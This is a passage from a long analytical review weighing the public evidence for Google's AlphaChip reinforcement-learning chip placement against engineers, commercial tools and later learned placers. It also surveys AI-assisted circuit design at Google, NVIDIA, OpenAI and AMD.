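Google hasn't published the number of blocks in any of these chips, so twenty-five layouts could be most of Trillium or a small part of it. In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an interview with Goldie and Mirhoseini, Goldie says that a TPU has "dozens of blocks" and that AlphaChip covered more of the blocks and more of the area each time, but she doesn't say what share of either it covered.

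In *Exciting Directions for ML Models and the Implications for Computing Hardware*, Dean and Vahdat (2023) compare AlphaChip with human experts on 37 blocks of a recent TPU. AlphaChip's layout was better on 26 blocks, equal on 7 and worse on 4. Guadarrama gives the same figures and identifies the chip as the TPU v5. If AlphaChip and the experts were equally good, the chance of AlphaChip winning at least 26 of the 30 decided blocks would be about 1 in 34,000, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result. But neither Dean and Vahdat nor Guadarrama explains in their slides what "better" meant, who judged it, or how many layouts each side could submit.

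The 37-block result is also hard to reconcile with the number of AlphaChip layouts that were manufactured. AlphaChip was better on 26 of the blocks, but Google used only 10 AlphaChip layouts in the v5e and 15 in the v5p. That is 27% of the 37 blocks if they all belonged to the v5e, or 41% if they all belonged to the v5p. Dean and Vahdat write that Google "used" the method for the 37 blocks, while Guadarrama writes that Google "tried" it, which fits the lower counts better. Google hasn't explained the difference. Engineers may have kept their own layouts where the gain was small, or finished some blocks before AlphaChip's layouts were ready.

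Google hasn't specified which blocks its average wirelength percentages cover. If they cover only the blocks where engineers chose AlphaChip's layout, they leave out its failures and make it look better than it was.

Little is public about the human layouts either. Dean told VentureBeat (*Google claims its AI can design computer chips in under 6 hours*) that experts revise a layout "many, many times over" with the help of design tools, so AlphaChip was compared with people using software, which is a harder test than people working alone. But Google hasn't disclosed which tools the engineers used, or whether they put as much effort into the later chips, when they could expect AlphaChip to produce a layout anyway.

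This makes it difficult to interpret the rise from 3.2% to 6.2%. Goldie attributes the growing margin to training on more blocks, which fits the *Nature* paper's finding that larger training sets gave better layouts. But Google also changed the program over these years, and each TPU has different blocks. Nobody outside Google can separate these causes without results for old and new versions of AlphaChip on the same blocks.

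Google's chip designers also cared more about other measures than wirelength. Goldie recalls that when she and Mirhoseini first showed the TPU team their results for half-perimeter wirelength, the engineers were "kind of angry". They wanted to see routed wirelength, congestion, timing violations, power and area. Yet wirelength is the only measure for which Google has published AlphaChip's average gain over the engineers in these chips. It has published timing and congestion figures for one Trillium block, but only to compare two versions of AlphaChip, and has published no power figures. A layout with much less wire can use only slightly less power. On the San Diego group's 45 nm BlackParrot, CMP's layout had 30% less wire than AlphaChip's but used only 3% less power.

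Google has also counted rule violations for the TPU v4 block pictured in the *Nature* paper, on which AlphaChip saved a modest 3% of the wire. In *ML for Chip Floorplanning*, Mirhoseini and Goldie report 1,789 violations of the factory's routing rules in AlphaChip's layout and 1,766 in the engineers', a difference they rightly call negligible. AlphaChip therefore didn't improve the block's routability, though one block can't represent a whole chip.

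### Keeping the best layout for each block

The TPU team can choose a layout method separately for each block of the chip. Each block has an owner, either one engineer or a small team. According to Goldie, the owner makes a layout, looks at AlphaChip's, and picks one. A method's layouts can be picked for many blocks without being better on average.

Suppose a chip has six blocks. The table gives invented wirelengths for three layouts of each block, with the engineers' layout set at 100. The engineers never see the third program's layouts.

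| Block | Engineers | AlphaChip | Third program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 92 | 90 |
| 2 | 100 | 94 | 95 |
| 3 | 100 | 96 | 91 |
| 4 | 100 | 104 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 108 | 103 |
| 6 | 100 | 112 | 99 |
| Average | 100 | 101 | 96 |

If engineers always keep the layout with less wire, they choose AlphaChip's for blocks 1, 2 and 3. Their company can then truthfully announce that AlphaChip laid out half the chip and cut wirelength on those blocks by an average of 6%. But over all six blocks, AlphaChip's layouts have 1% more wire than the engineers'.

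AlphaChip is still useful in this example because the engineers can take the better of the two layouts for each block. Their average is then 97, or 3% less wire than they would have used on their own. A second source of layouts can improve a chip even if it is slightly worse on average, as long as its layouts are better for some blocks.

The third program would have been more useful. It beats AlphaChip on five of the six blocks, and choosing between its layouts and the engineers' would have lowered the average to 95.5. The company's announcement would still be true, but its readers could not know that a better program existed.

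In Google's comparison on 37 blocks, AlphaChip beat the engineers on 26 and lost on 4, so the layouts used in the TPU v5 weren't just a few lucky results from a method that usually lost to them. The comparison didn't include an annealing program or a commercial placer, so it doesn't show how AlphaChip performs against either.

### The blind study

Google compared AlphaChip with two commercial placers in a blind study in May 2020. AlphaChip beat one program by 13 blocks to 4 and the other by 15 to 1. *That Chip Has Sailed* adds that AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by the human experts and then the commercial programs.

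This is the best evidence for AlphaChip over commercial software. The judges were the people who had to make the blocks work, and they didn't know where each layout came from. If AlphaChip and the first program were equally good, AlphaChip would score 13–4 or better about one time in 40. A score of 15–1 or better against an equally good second program would be far less likely.

But blind judging can't correct for unequal numbers of attempts. Chatterjee alleges that AlphaChip's 13 first places came from eight variants of the method. If Google tried all eight on every block, and the engineers and the two commercial programs each submitted one layout, then 8 of the 11 layouts for each block were AlphaChip's. If all 11 were equally good on average, AlphaChip would be expected to come first on 14 to 15 of the 20 blocks, slightly more than the 13 it won. The real advantage would be smaller, because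 variants of one method tend to produce similar layouts. The calculation also depends on Chatterjee's account, which no court has tested.

*Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* raises the same possibility for Google's production chips. Markov argues that timing varies so much between runs that many attempts with different settings could eventually yield a good result, though this would take a lot of computing time. He adds that engineers could also run annealing many times. Repeated attempts are legitimate in chip design, where only the final layout counts, but the results can't fairly rank two methods that had different numbers of attempts.

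Google's authors say that the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons, and they don't name the two programs or give power, timing or wirelength figures. Markov replies that researchers bound by such licences can instead compare their method with academic software and other earlier methods, and should then claim only large improvements. He also points to an allegation in Chatterjee's lawsuit that Google got better results with commercial tools before submitting the *Nature* paper.

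The licences are a plausible reason for withholding the figures, although the San Diego group has since published detailed results for Cadence's CMP. A university's agreement with Cadence may differ from Google's. The study is more than six years old, so it can't show how AlphaChip compares with the software chip designers use today.

### A second team at Google

While preparing the code for its 2022 release, the TF-Agents team reproduced the *Nature* results, first with the original program and then with its own version. According to *That Chip Has Sailed*, the preparation took more than a year and included removing links to Google's internal systems and checking that the release complied with export controls.

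Repeating the results with rewritten code makes it improbable that AlphaChip's own figures came from a programming mistake, because an accidental error in the first version is unlikely to reappear in the second. But Google has published no figures from the replication, and it involved people from the original project. Guadarrama's slides list three leaders of the work on the released code, two of whom, Azalia Mirhoseini and Joe Jiang, co-wrote the *Nature* paper. The slides also describe the work as a collaboration with the TPU design team.

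### MediaTek

MediaTek, a large designer of phone chips, is the only outside company that Google names as a user. Google DeepMind published a statement from SR Tsai, a senior vice-president at MediaTek, with its September 2024 announcement. Tsai wrote that MediaTek had been extending the method "in combination with the industry's best practices" and that this made design more efficient. Google DeepMind says the extended version sped up work on MediaTek's most advanced chips and improved their power, performance and area.

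MediaTek has its own chip designers, so its decision to build on AlphaChip suggests that they found something useful in it. But the announcement gives no figures and doesn't name a chip or the method that the extended version improved on. MediaTek combined AlphaChip with other techniques, and those may account for some or all of the gain.

MediaTek also does business with Google. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* reports that MediaTek has joined Broadcom as a design partner for the eighth-generation TPUs. The report came out after Tsai's statement and doesn't show that the relationship influenced the statement, but the relationship is a reason to want measurements in addition to Tsai's praise.

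### Would Google risk a TPU?

Google's authors argue that the company wouldn't put inferior layouts into a multi-billion-dollar chip to support a research paper. An interview with Goldie and Mirhoseini makes this more convincing by explaining why engineers might have hesitated to use AlphaChip. Its layouts looked strange, with macros in curves and rings instead of neat rows. An engineer who chose one had to take responsibility for it, and might seem to be admitting that a program had done the job better. Goldie and Mirhoseini showed the TPU team new data every week for about two years. Mirhoseini adds that the first chip with AlphaChip layouts worked when it came back from the factory.

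These engineers had good reasons to prefer their own layouts, so they were probably biased against AlphaChip's. Goldie says that AlphaChip had to be "better in every single metric" before they would accept it. That can't be literally true if the *Nature* paper's results are typical, because the engineers' layout beat AlphaChip's on at least one measure for each of the paper's five TPU blocks. Still, Markov's suggestion that Google was "dogfooding", or using its own method even though better ones existed, fits poorly with a process in which each block's owner could refuse AlphaChip's layout.

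The argument is weaker than it sounds, though, because a layout can be better than one alternative and still worse than another. The engineers compared AlphaChip's layouts with their own, but Google has never said that they also had layouts from a strong annealing program. Chatterjee's team reported good results from annealing in October 2020, two months after the v5e tape-out but well before those of the v5p and Trillium. The TPU team could have tried annealing on either later chip, but there is no public record that it did.

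A layout can also be worse than the best available without visibly harming the chip. The slowest paths on a chip limit its clock speed, so improving the layout of a block that already meets its timing target with room to spare won't make the chip faster. If the wires in such a block were somewhat longer, the chip would use a little more power but still work as planned. Markov suggests that Google used AlphaChip on blocks of this kind. He has no evidence, but Google could easily refute the suggestion by naming the blocks. It has named only the types of block that AlphaChip trains on, such as memory controllers, network blocks and data buffers.

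Commercial placers are a better test of Google's argument than annealing, because the engineers already worked with commercial tools. If one of those tools had regularly produced much better layouts of TPU blocks, the engineers would have had good reason to choose them, but they accepted more AlphaChip layouts in each new TPU from the v5e to Trillium. This is indirect evidence that commercial software did not have the same lead on TPU blocks that CMP had on the San Diego circuits. It doesn't prove that AlphaChip was ahead, since the engineers may have stopped trying automatic placers after poor results in a 2020 study. According to Chatterjee, CMP failed in more than a third of its runs in that study, while the San Diego group got complete layouts from it on every circuit.

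AlphaChip may also have an advantage inside Google that outside tests wouldn't show. A chip design changes many times before tape-out, and each change requires a new layout. Guadarrama reports that a pre-trained network gives a fairly good estimate of the new layout's quality within seconds, or within one to two hours with fine-tuning. Markov accepts that using reinforcement learning for repeated revisions of a design would be "a valid context", but notes that the *Nature* paper doesn't describe this use. Speed alone wouldn't favour AlphaChip over CMP, which needed only 20 minutes for the 45 nm BlackParrot. AlphaChip would also have to produce better layouts by drawing on what it learned from earlier versions of the same block. Google hasn't published a comparison with commercial software under those conditions.

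## Learned placement by other groups since 2021

A better-designed learning program might place macros well whether or not AlphaChip does. Several university groups have tried to build one, testing their programs on public circuits. They have reduced estimated wirelength by rewarding the network more often and correcting its early mistakes. On finished layouts, however, their placers still tend to lose to Hier-RTLMP, a free program that uses no machine learning. One of the best recent results comes from a network that predicts timing rather than from reinforcement learning.

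### A reward after every macro

MaskPlace, a method from 2022, rewards the network after each macro is placed, whereas AlphaChip gives a reward only at the end. MaskPlace calculates how much half-perimeter wirelength the next macro would add in each cell of the grid (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, *RollPlace*, 2026). The network receives these figures as an image, along with images of the legal positions and the layout so far. AlphaChip's network uses a graph of the connections instead.

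The earlier example with three macros shows the benefit. Macro A is in cell (1,1). In the row layout, B adds 2 to the wirelength and C adds 1. In the corner layout, B adds 4 and C adds nothing. The totals are still 3 and 4, but the training procedure can now attribute the difference to B's position. The drawback is that MaskPlace counts only the wires between macros.

ChiPFormer, from 2023, moved training offline. The network learns from a stored collection of layouts and then needs only a short fine-tuning on each new circuit. On eight circuits, Zhou and colleagues measured 16 to 29 minutes for fine-tuning ChiPFormer, compared with 103 to 172 minutes for MaskPlace. ChiPFormer's times exclude the offline training, much as Google's six-hour figure excluded pre-training. The analytical placer DREAMPlace took less than seven minutes on every circuit.

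### Revising a finished layout

MaskPlace and ChiPFormer still place macros one at a time, so a bad early choice restricts all the later ones. Diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, instead start with random positions for all the components and move them together in many small steps, having learned from examples how to reach a plausible layout. *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) lists diffusion models among the newer learned placers, most of which still aim mainly to reduce estimated wire length.

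RollPlace keeps the sequence but goes back to correct it. It starts with 20 complete layouts, which can come from a learned placer or from simple rules. In each round, it selects a promising layout, lifts out 10 to 50 macros at random, and puts them back one by one where they add the least wirelength. It does this 30 times, keeps the best result, and stores it in a tree of layouts. To select a layout, it works down the tree and picks the position with the highest score for each macro:

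score = value + C × √(ln(visits to all the alternatives) / visits to this one)

The value is higher when layouts with that position have had short wires. The second term is larger for positions that the search has rarely tried. If the positions have had 100 visits in total, this term is 0.68 × C for a position with 10 visits and 0.30 × C for one with 50.

The search shortened the initial layouts' estimated wirelength by about 30% on average. After 1,000 rounds, RollPlace produced shorter wires between macros than six other programs did on six of eight circuits from a 2005 contest. But the search contains no neural network, and repeatedly changing a complete layout is more like simulated annealing than AlphaChip, so RollPlace's success is little evidence for reinforcement learning.

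### Macro wirelength and the finished chip

Many papers on learned placement report only this kind of result. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025), a comparison of search methods for placement, explains that such results are appealing because a circuit has so few macros that a program can calculate the wirelength between them very quickly. The 2005 contest files also lack the timing data that a full evaluation needs.

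Short wires between macros don't guarantee short wires overall. When Zhou and colleagues added the standard cells to six of the contest circuits, the macro positions supplied with the files gave 7% to 34% less estimated wirelength than the best of four learned placers. RollPlace reduced it by a further 2% to 18%, but in this test it started from the supplied positions and minimized the wirelength of the whole circuit.

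They also took 19 newer circuits through routing with OpenROAD, using an open 45 nm library. The table gives each program's average rank among the five, where 1 is best. EfficientPlace combines reinforcement learning with a tree search, and WireMask-EA improves layouts with an evolutionary search that uses MaskPlace's wirelength map.

| Program | Estimated macro wirelength | Routed wirelength | WNS | TNS | Power |
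|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 2.42 | 4.11 | 3.79 | 3.58 | 3.63 |
| EfficientPlace | 2.47 | 3.58 | 3.11 | 3.58 | 3.26 |
| DREAMPlace | 2.63 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.95 | 2.79 |
| Hier-RTLMP | 3.63 | 2.58 | 2.37 | 2.05 | 1.74 |
| RollPlace | 3.84 | 2.00 | 2.84 | 2.84 | 2.47 |

The ranking by estimated macro wirelength is almost the reverse of the ranking by routed wirelength. WireMask-EA has the best macro wirelength but is worst or joint worst on every other measure. RollPlace has the longest macro wirelength, probably because Zhou and colleagues had it place 64 clusters of standard cells along with the macros, but it has the shortest routed wirelength.

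Hier-RTLMP, the macro placer built into OpenROAD, leads on timing and power. It follows the structure of the original RTL code, keeping together parts that exchange data. It also tries to avoid awkward gaps and notches between macros. Kahng helped develop it but took no part in this test. Hier-RTLMP's predecessor, RTL-MP, arranged groups of components by simulated annealing.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) got similar results from a larger benchmark. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* presented ChiPBench, a set of 20 circuits for testing placers through to the final PPA. Chen and Han report that all six AI placers in that study produced worse PPA than Hier-RTLMP, and that macro wirelength had a correlation of only −0.08 with WNS. Wang and colleagues blame the neglect of regular arrangement and data flow. Several of them had also developed the learned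 placer EfficientPlace, so they had no obvious reason to make such placers look bad.

Individual results from these benchmarks are less reliable than the overall pattern. In the ChiPBench figures that Chen and Han reprint, DREAMPlace's TNS on ariane136, a version of Ariane, is more than five times as bad as Hier-RTLMP's. When Zhou and colleagues ran the same circuit, DREAMPlace's TNS was less than half as bad as Hier-RTLMP's. Different software versions or settings might explain the reversal, but a lead on a handful of circuits needs confirmation.

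### Learning from experts' layouts

If wirelength is the wrong reward, a program could try to learn a better one from people. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) do this in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, a study from Nanjing University and Huawei. They collected 50 layouts made with an expert's help for each of two circuits. The layouts show only the macros' final positions, so the researchers assumed a placement order and treated each layout as a series of moves.

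They then trained a reward model in two ways. EIM-P compares the expert's position for a macro with a random legal one, and learns to score the expert's higher. Training raises this quantity:

log σ(score of expert's position − score of random position), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

σ is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.88 when the expert's score is 2 higher. EIM-D uses the whole series of moves to learn a reward that would make the expert's choices sensible. A placement network then trains on that reward. The network has the same design as MaskPlace's, so comparing the two mainly tests the reward.

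On ariane133, one of the two training circuits, the finished layouts compare as follows.

| Source of the layout | Routed wirelength (m) | WNS (ns) | TNS (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskPlace | 7.21 | −1.28 | −3,760 |
| EIM-D | 8.91 | −1.15 | −3,067 |
| EIM-P | 9.16 | −1.17 | −3,147 |
| Experts | 7.71 | −1.04 | −2,767 |

MaskPlace had the shortest wires and the worst timing. The learned rewards improved the timing but lengthened the wires by about a quarter, and the experts beat both EIM versions on all three measures. On the other training circuit, superblue1, EIM-P had better WNS than the experts and EIM-D had less horizontal congestion, but the experts did better on the other four measures. "Expert-level" is therefore too generous, even for circuits the reward models had trained on.

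Learning from experts carried over to some new circuits. On seven circuits that the reward model was not trained on, EIM-D's wires were 9% shorter on average than MaskPlace's, and EIM-D had the best average rank of five programs on TNS, though not on WNS. EIM-P identified the expert's position 99% of the time on ariane136, which closely resembles its training circuit, but only 9% of the time on superblue18, no better than a random model. Chen and colleagues did not compare their methods with Hier-RTLMP, although they used OpenROAD, which includes it. Their results show that a better reward improves reinforcement learning, but not that it makes reinforcement learning the best method.

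### Predicting the timing

Another remedy is to measure what engineers want and train a network to predict it. Chen and Han tested how far through the design process a program has to go to get a trustworthy measurement. They made 20 layouts of each of ten circuits by varying Hier-RTLMP's settings, then compared the ranking at each stage with the final ranking by WNS.

| Measurement | Average rank correlation with final WNS | Hours per layout |
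|---|---|---|
| Estimated wirelength | −0.03 | Under 0.01 |
| Timing before the clock tree | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Timing after the clock tree | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Timing after rough routing | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 | 3.7 |

Among these reasonable layouts, wirelength was useless as a guide to the slowest path, so the San Diego group's finding that Google's proxy cost hardly predicts timing seems to reflect a general problem with quick estimates. All the layouts came from one competent placer, though, so wirelength might still separate good layouts from terrible ones.

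Measuring timing after rough routing gives a good guide but takes 12 minutes per layout. Groeneveld estimated that AlphaChip goes through roughly 25,000 rounds in six hours of training. Measuring the timing in every round would take about 5,000 hours if the measurements ran one after another. Chen and Han instead measured 5,000 layouts in advance, which took about 63 hours with 16 jobs running at once. They then trained a network on these measurements to predict the timing from the positions of the macros and standard cells.

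Their method, PPAPlace, adds the network's prediction to DREAMPlace's usual objective:

cost = wirelength + a × density + b × (predicted WNS + predicted TNS)

Here lateness counts as a positive penalty. The prediction is a smooth function of the positions, so DREAMPlace can minimize it as it does wirelength, even though timing itself isn't smooth. After DREAMPlace has found a rough layout, the program gradually raises b from zero. A final step adjusts the macros again.

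On five circuits outside the training set, PPAPlace improved on Hier-RTLMP by an average of 22% in WNS and 51% in TNS, with almost no change in power. Ordinary DREAMPlace was 61% worse than Hier-RTLMP in WNS and 92% worse in TNS, so the prediction made a large difference. The next-best method, Re²MaP, uses hand-written rules and improved on Hier-RTLMP by 11% in WNS and 39% in TNS.

PPAPlace is good evidence that machine learning can help with placement, but the reported gains may be too high. Three of the five test circuits are closely related to circuits in the training set. On the other two, both versions of Ariane, the gains fell to 15% and 38%. Chen and Han also chose the weight b by trying four values on one of the test circuits. They tested only 45 nm designs and did not include a commercial placer.

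### What vendors sell

Chip-design companies buy software that uses reinforcement learning, but mostly for purposes other than placement. According to Chen and Han, DSO.ai from Synopsys and Cerebrus from Cadence use it to tune the settings of design tools. A layout program has many settings, such as how tightly to pack the cells or how much effort to spend reducing congestion. The tuner picks a combination, runs the program, evaluates the result, and tries another. The layout program's own algorithms still place every macro.

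Tuning is in some ways easier than placing macros directly. The tuner chooses a limited number of settings instead of positions for several hundred macros, and it can judge them by the finished layout, though it can still fail if it uses a poor score. AutoDMP tunes 16 of DREAMPlace's settings with a statistical search, without reinforcement learning, and judges layouts by estimates made before routing. In Chen and Han's comparison, its average TNS was 76% worse than Hier-RTLMP's. Because tuning is a different problem from placement, sales of DSO.ai and Cerebrus are not evidence that a neural network can place macros well.

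Thomas Andersen, the vice-president for AI at Synopsys, made a similar distinction during a 2026 panel discussion that Semiconductor Engineering published as *AI’s Potential And Limitations In Chip Design*. He said people had tried reinforcement learning in the core algorithms of design software, but it "hasn't really panned out". He doubted that AI would be better at placing millions of objects, and said Synopsys was concentrating on tasks that engineers now do by hand, such as debugging.

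Synopsys sells software that competes with AlphaChip, and Andersen neither gave data nor said which attempts he meant. But he isn't sceptical of reinforcement learning in general, having led the team that brought DSO.ai to market (Synopsys, *Understanding the Role of AI in Chip Design*, 2021), a product the company has compared to AlphaGo. His remark also fits the public benchmarks. Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from Cadence and IBM, are more positive about reinforcement learning in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation*. They credit it with "some success" in macro placement, but warn that AI models often fail on unfamiliar designs and recommend combining them with traditional algorithms.

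Synopsys has itself explored reinforcement learning in the design process. Its clock and optimization teams worked with researchers at Georgia Tech to develop RL-CCD. One of the Synopsys engineers recalled that the group "finally converged on RL" after six months of trying ideas. RL-CCD doesn't place macros, so it contradicts Andersen's broad statement but not his doubts about placement. The main counterexample to those doubts is still the use of AlphaChip at Google and MediaTek.

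## Other AI contributions to the design of AI chips

AlphaChip is no longer the only evidence that AI can improve the chips it runs on. AI systems at Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI have redesigned arithmetic circuits, the parts of a chip that add and multiply. This work happens before layout, when engineers decide what logic a circuit should contain. Its results are easier to check than AlphaChip's, because software can compare what the old and new circuits compute and then measure both. It is still hard to know how much engineers or ordinary design software would have improved the circuits without AI.

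Training sets the billions of numbers inside an AI model, and inference uses the finished model to answer requests. TPUs and NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can do both, but OpenAI built its first chip for inference only.

### AlphaEvolve and the TPU

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, engineers supply a working program and a procedure that scores it automatically. Google's Gemini language models propose changes, the procedure scores each new version, and the best versions go into later prompts as examples to build on.

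*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a test of the system on Verilog, a language for writing RTL code. The test used an arithmetic circuit from the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit, which does much of the calculation for AI models. Google's engineers had already optimized it thoroughly. AlphaEvolve had to reduce the circuit's area and power without changing what it computes, and it found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits.

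A circuit can have bits it doesn't need. Suppose it multiplies two 4-bit numbers, each between 0 and 15. The largest possible product is 225, which fits in 8 bits. If the code reserves 10 bits for the result, the top two are always zero. An engineer can delete them, along with any logic that handles them, without changing any answer.

TPU designers confirmed that AlphaEvolve's version was correct, and Google included it in the design of an upcoming TPU. But Novikov and colleagues report that the synthesis software independently found the same improvement, so the manufactured circuit would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. They don't report how much area or power the change saved. The result shows that a language model can find a correct improvement in experts' code, but it is very weak evidence that AlphaEvolve made the TPU better.

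### NVIDIA's adders and standard cells

NVIDIA's PrefixRL uses reinforcement learning, as AlphaChip does, but it designs circuits, such as adders, instead of placing macros. When an adder sums two numbers, a carry from the lowest digit can affect every digit above it. Designers can arrange the logic that passes carries along in a huge number of ways, and the faster arrangements usually take more area. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, PrefixRL is rewarded for meeting the timing limits with as little area and power as possible. Its 64-bit adder takes up 25% less area than an equivalent one from standard design tools.

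These circuits have been used in chips that train AI models. In a 2022 post on NVIDIA's developer blog, Roy, Raiman and Godil wrote that the company's Hopper GPUs contained nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. A single adder is a tiny part of a GPU, and the number of instances doesn't show how much area was saved across the whole chip.

A second NVIDIA program, NVCell, does work closer to AlphaChip's, laying out individual standard cells. The job used to take eight engineers about ten months, and NVCell does it overnight on one GPU. NVIDIA reports that the cells match or beat the human versions in area, power and speed. A cell is so small that software can measure its area and check it against the factory's rules almost immediately, which it can't do for a layout of several hundred macros.

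### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI announced Jalapeño, its first chip, in June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design with help from the chipmaker Broadcom. The chip is for inference. OpenAI still depends heavily on NVIDIA and others for training, according to Axios' later report, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, TechInsights expects NVIDIA to remain OpenAI's supplier for training.

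When OpenAI and Broadcom presented the chip, they said only that OpenAI's models had sped up parts of the design, and Tom's Hardware found the extent of this help unclear. In November OpenAI published a fuller account, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), summarizes its figures. From early 2025, a model that the article identifies as GPT-4o suggested changes to the chip's matrix unit, which multiplies large tables of numbers, and its vector unit, which does other arithmetic on long rows of numbers.

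| Part of Jalapeño | Reduction in standard-cell area | Time to produce a result |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier | About 15% | One clock cycle instead of two |
| One adder | About 15% | Two clock cycles, as before |
| Whole vector unit | About 13% | – |
| Whole matrix unit | About 10% | – |

The multiplier is the most impressive of these, because designers usually have to use more area to gain speed. The percentages count only standard cells, so a unit that also contains memory blocks would shrink by a smaller percentage. The whole chip must have shrunk by even less, unless the rest of it shrank as much.

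OpenAI reports that its first tests of the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. Such tests can show that the new circuits work at full speed, but they can't directly measure the area saved, because OpenAI never manufactured a version without the changes. The figures for the two units are OpenAI's own estimates.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had earlier spoken of "massive area reductions", according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. A saving of 10% to 15% in circuits that people had already optimized is valuable, but "massive" is too strong. Brockman also said human designers would have needed weeks to find the same optimizations. If so, the model mainly saved time, and OpenAI's engineers might have produced a similar chip without it if they had had a later deadline.

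The schedule is hard to credit to AI. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the team went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. The company's June announcement had given the same nine months for the longer journey "from design to production". Jon Peddie Research puts tape-out at roughly 16 months, perhaps because it starts counting earlier. Either would be quick for a company's first chip, and *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI halved the usual development time.

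SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, takes the project as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but it also credits OpenAI's spending, pragmatic design decisions and skilled team. Nobody has designed the same chip with the same team and budget but without AI, so there is no way to tell how many months the models saved.

OpenAI's performance figures don't isolate the models' contribution either, since they measure the whole system, including its architecture, memory and software. They also depend heavily on the basis of comparison. SemiAnalysis and OpenAI's engineers tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis created. On the language model GPT-OSS 120B, Jalapeño's peak output per watt was 1.9 times that of NVIDIA's GB200. At the fastest response speed the NVIDIA system could reach, the ratio was 54.

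Those ratios use each chip's power rating, 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 for the GB200. Multiplying by those ratings gives Jalapeño a lead of only about 11% in output per chip. On the other two models OpenAI tested, NVIDIA's GB300 would be ahead per chip. Output per watt is a sensible measure for a company short of electricity, but one short of chips might prefer output per chip.

### AMD's processors

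OpenAI's models have also worked on chips from AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs. They rewrote the RTL code of important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU, and 凤凰网 reports that PPA improved by up to 14%. OpenAI says this is about a year's normal progress, made in under five months. AMD used some of the changes in designs it recently sent to the factory and put others into its production files for later versions. AMD also confirmed PPA gains of less than 10% on blocks of its next flagship general-purpose processor.

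*OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) applies the best result on an individual block, 14%, to the whole GPU. The average could be much lower. A single percentage for PPA is also hard to interpret because it combines power, speed and area. A block with 14% less area and unchanged power could be worth less to AMD than one with 8% less of each. As with AlphaChip's proxy cost, the result depends on the weight given to each part.

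The AMD work is nevertheless better evidence of AI's ability than Jalapeño. OpenAI's hardware team was designing its first chip on a tight schedule, so it may have left obvious improvements for the models to find. AMD has designed GPUs for many years, and these blocks were already highly optimized. AMD's engineers also had to accept the changes before the company paid to manufacture them. AMD isn't a neutral judge, though. In CRN Asia's *AMD calls OpenAI ‘early design partner’ for MI450*, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, describes OpenAI as a customer and an early design partner for a new GPU.

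The partnership may also bring OpenAI's improvements to hardware used for training. Su said OpenAI had given AMD feedback on what the MI450, a data-centre GPU, would need for both training and inference. If the flagship GPU in OpenAI's report belongs to the same line, the models will have improved a chip that can be used to train their successors.

### Two small public processors

OpenAI's third set of results comes from PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small processors whose code is public. Both use RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can carry out. In one task, a model had to speed up an existing processor, and in the other it had to write a new one from a specification.

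OpenAI scored 9,881 runs in all. With a limit of about 112,000 tokens (pieces of text) per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors in the first task. Its score on PicoRV32 was about double that of GPT-6 Astra, released only a few months earlier. All five models that OpenAI tested scored higher when they wrote a processor from scratch. On a normalized scale, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged just over 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex.

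The higher scores don't necessarily make the new designs better products. OpenAI acknowledges that a model starting from a specification could leave out features of the original, such as performance counters or some extra instructions. The company says future tests need limits on area and timing checks after physical synthesis. Without them, a model could score well with a processor that is too big or too slow to be useful.

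PicoRV32 is also easy to improve on. Its designer optimized it for small size, so a model can make it faster just by trading small size for speed. The results are good evidence that OpenAI's newer models are better at hardware design than its older ones, but little evidence of how the models compare with engineers trying to build a fast processor. Neither processor is an AI chip, and OpenAI tested the designs only in software.

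Unlike Google's tests on TPU blocks, part of this experiment is open to outsiders, because anyone can download both processors and pay to use the models.

### Checking a circuit and judging a layout

Chip designers use equivalence checkers to test whether a new circuit always gives the same outputs as the old one. Trying every input to a 64-bit adder would take about 10^22 years at a billion pairs of numbers a second, because there are 2^128 pairs. The checker instead treats both circuits as logical formulas and looks for an input that would make their outputs differ. If it proves that no such input exists, the new circuit can safely replace the old one. Synthesis software can then estimate the area, power and speed of each.

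This makes circuit design a good task for language models, which make many mistakes. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents for chip design, reports that GPT-4o passes only about 63% of the problems in a standard test of Verilog writing. If each attempt at a problem independently had that chance of success, three attempts would all fail only 5% of the time. A design team can therefore let an unreliable model try repeatedly and throw away whatever fails the checks. OpenAI's models worked in a similar way on AMD's chips, using Synopsys tools to test whether a rewritten block still did the same job and how its PPA had changed.

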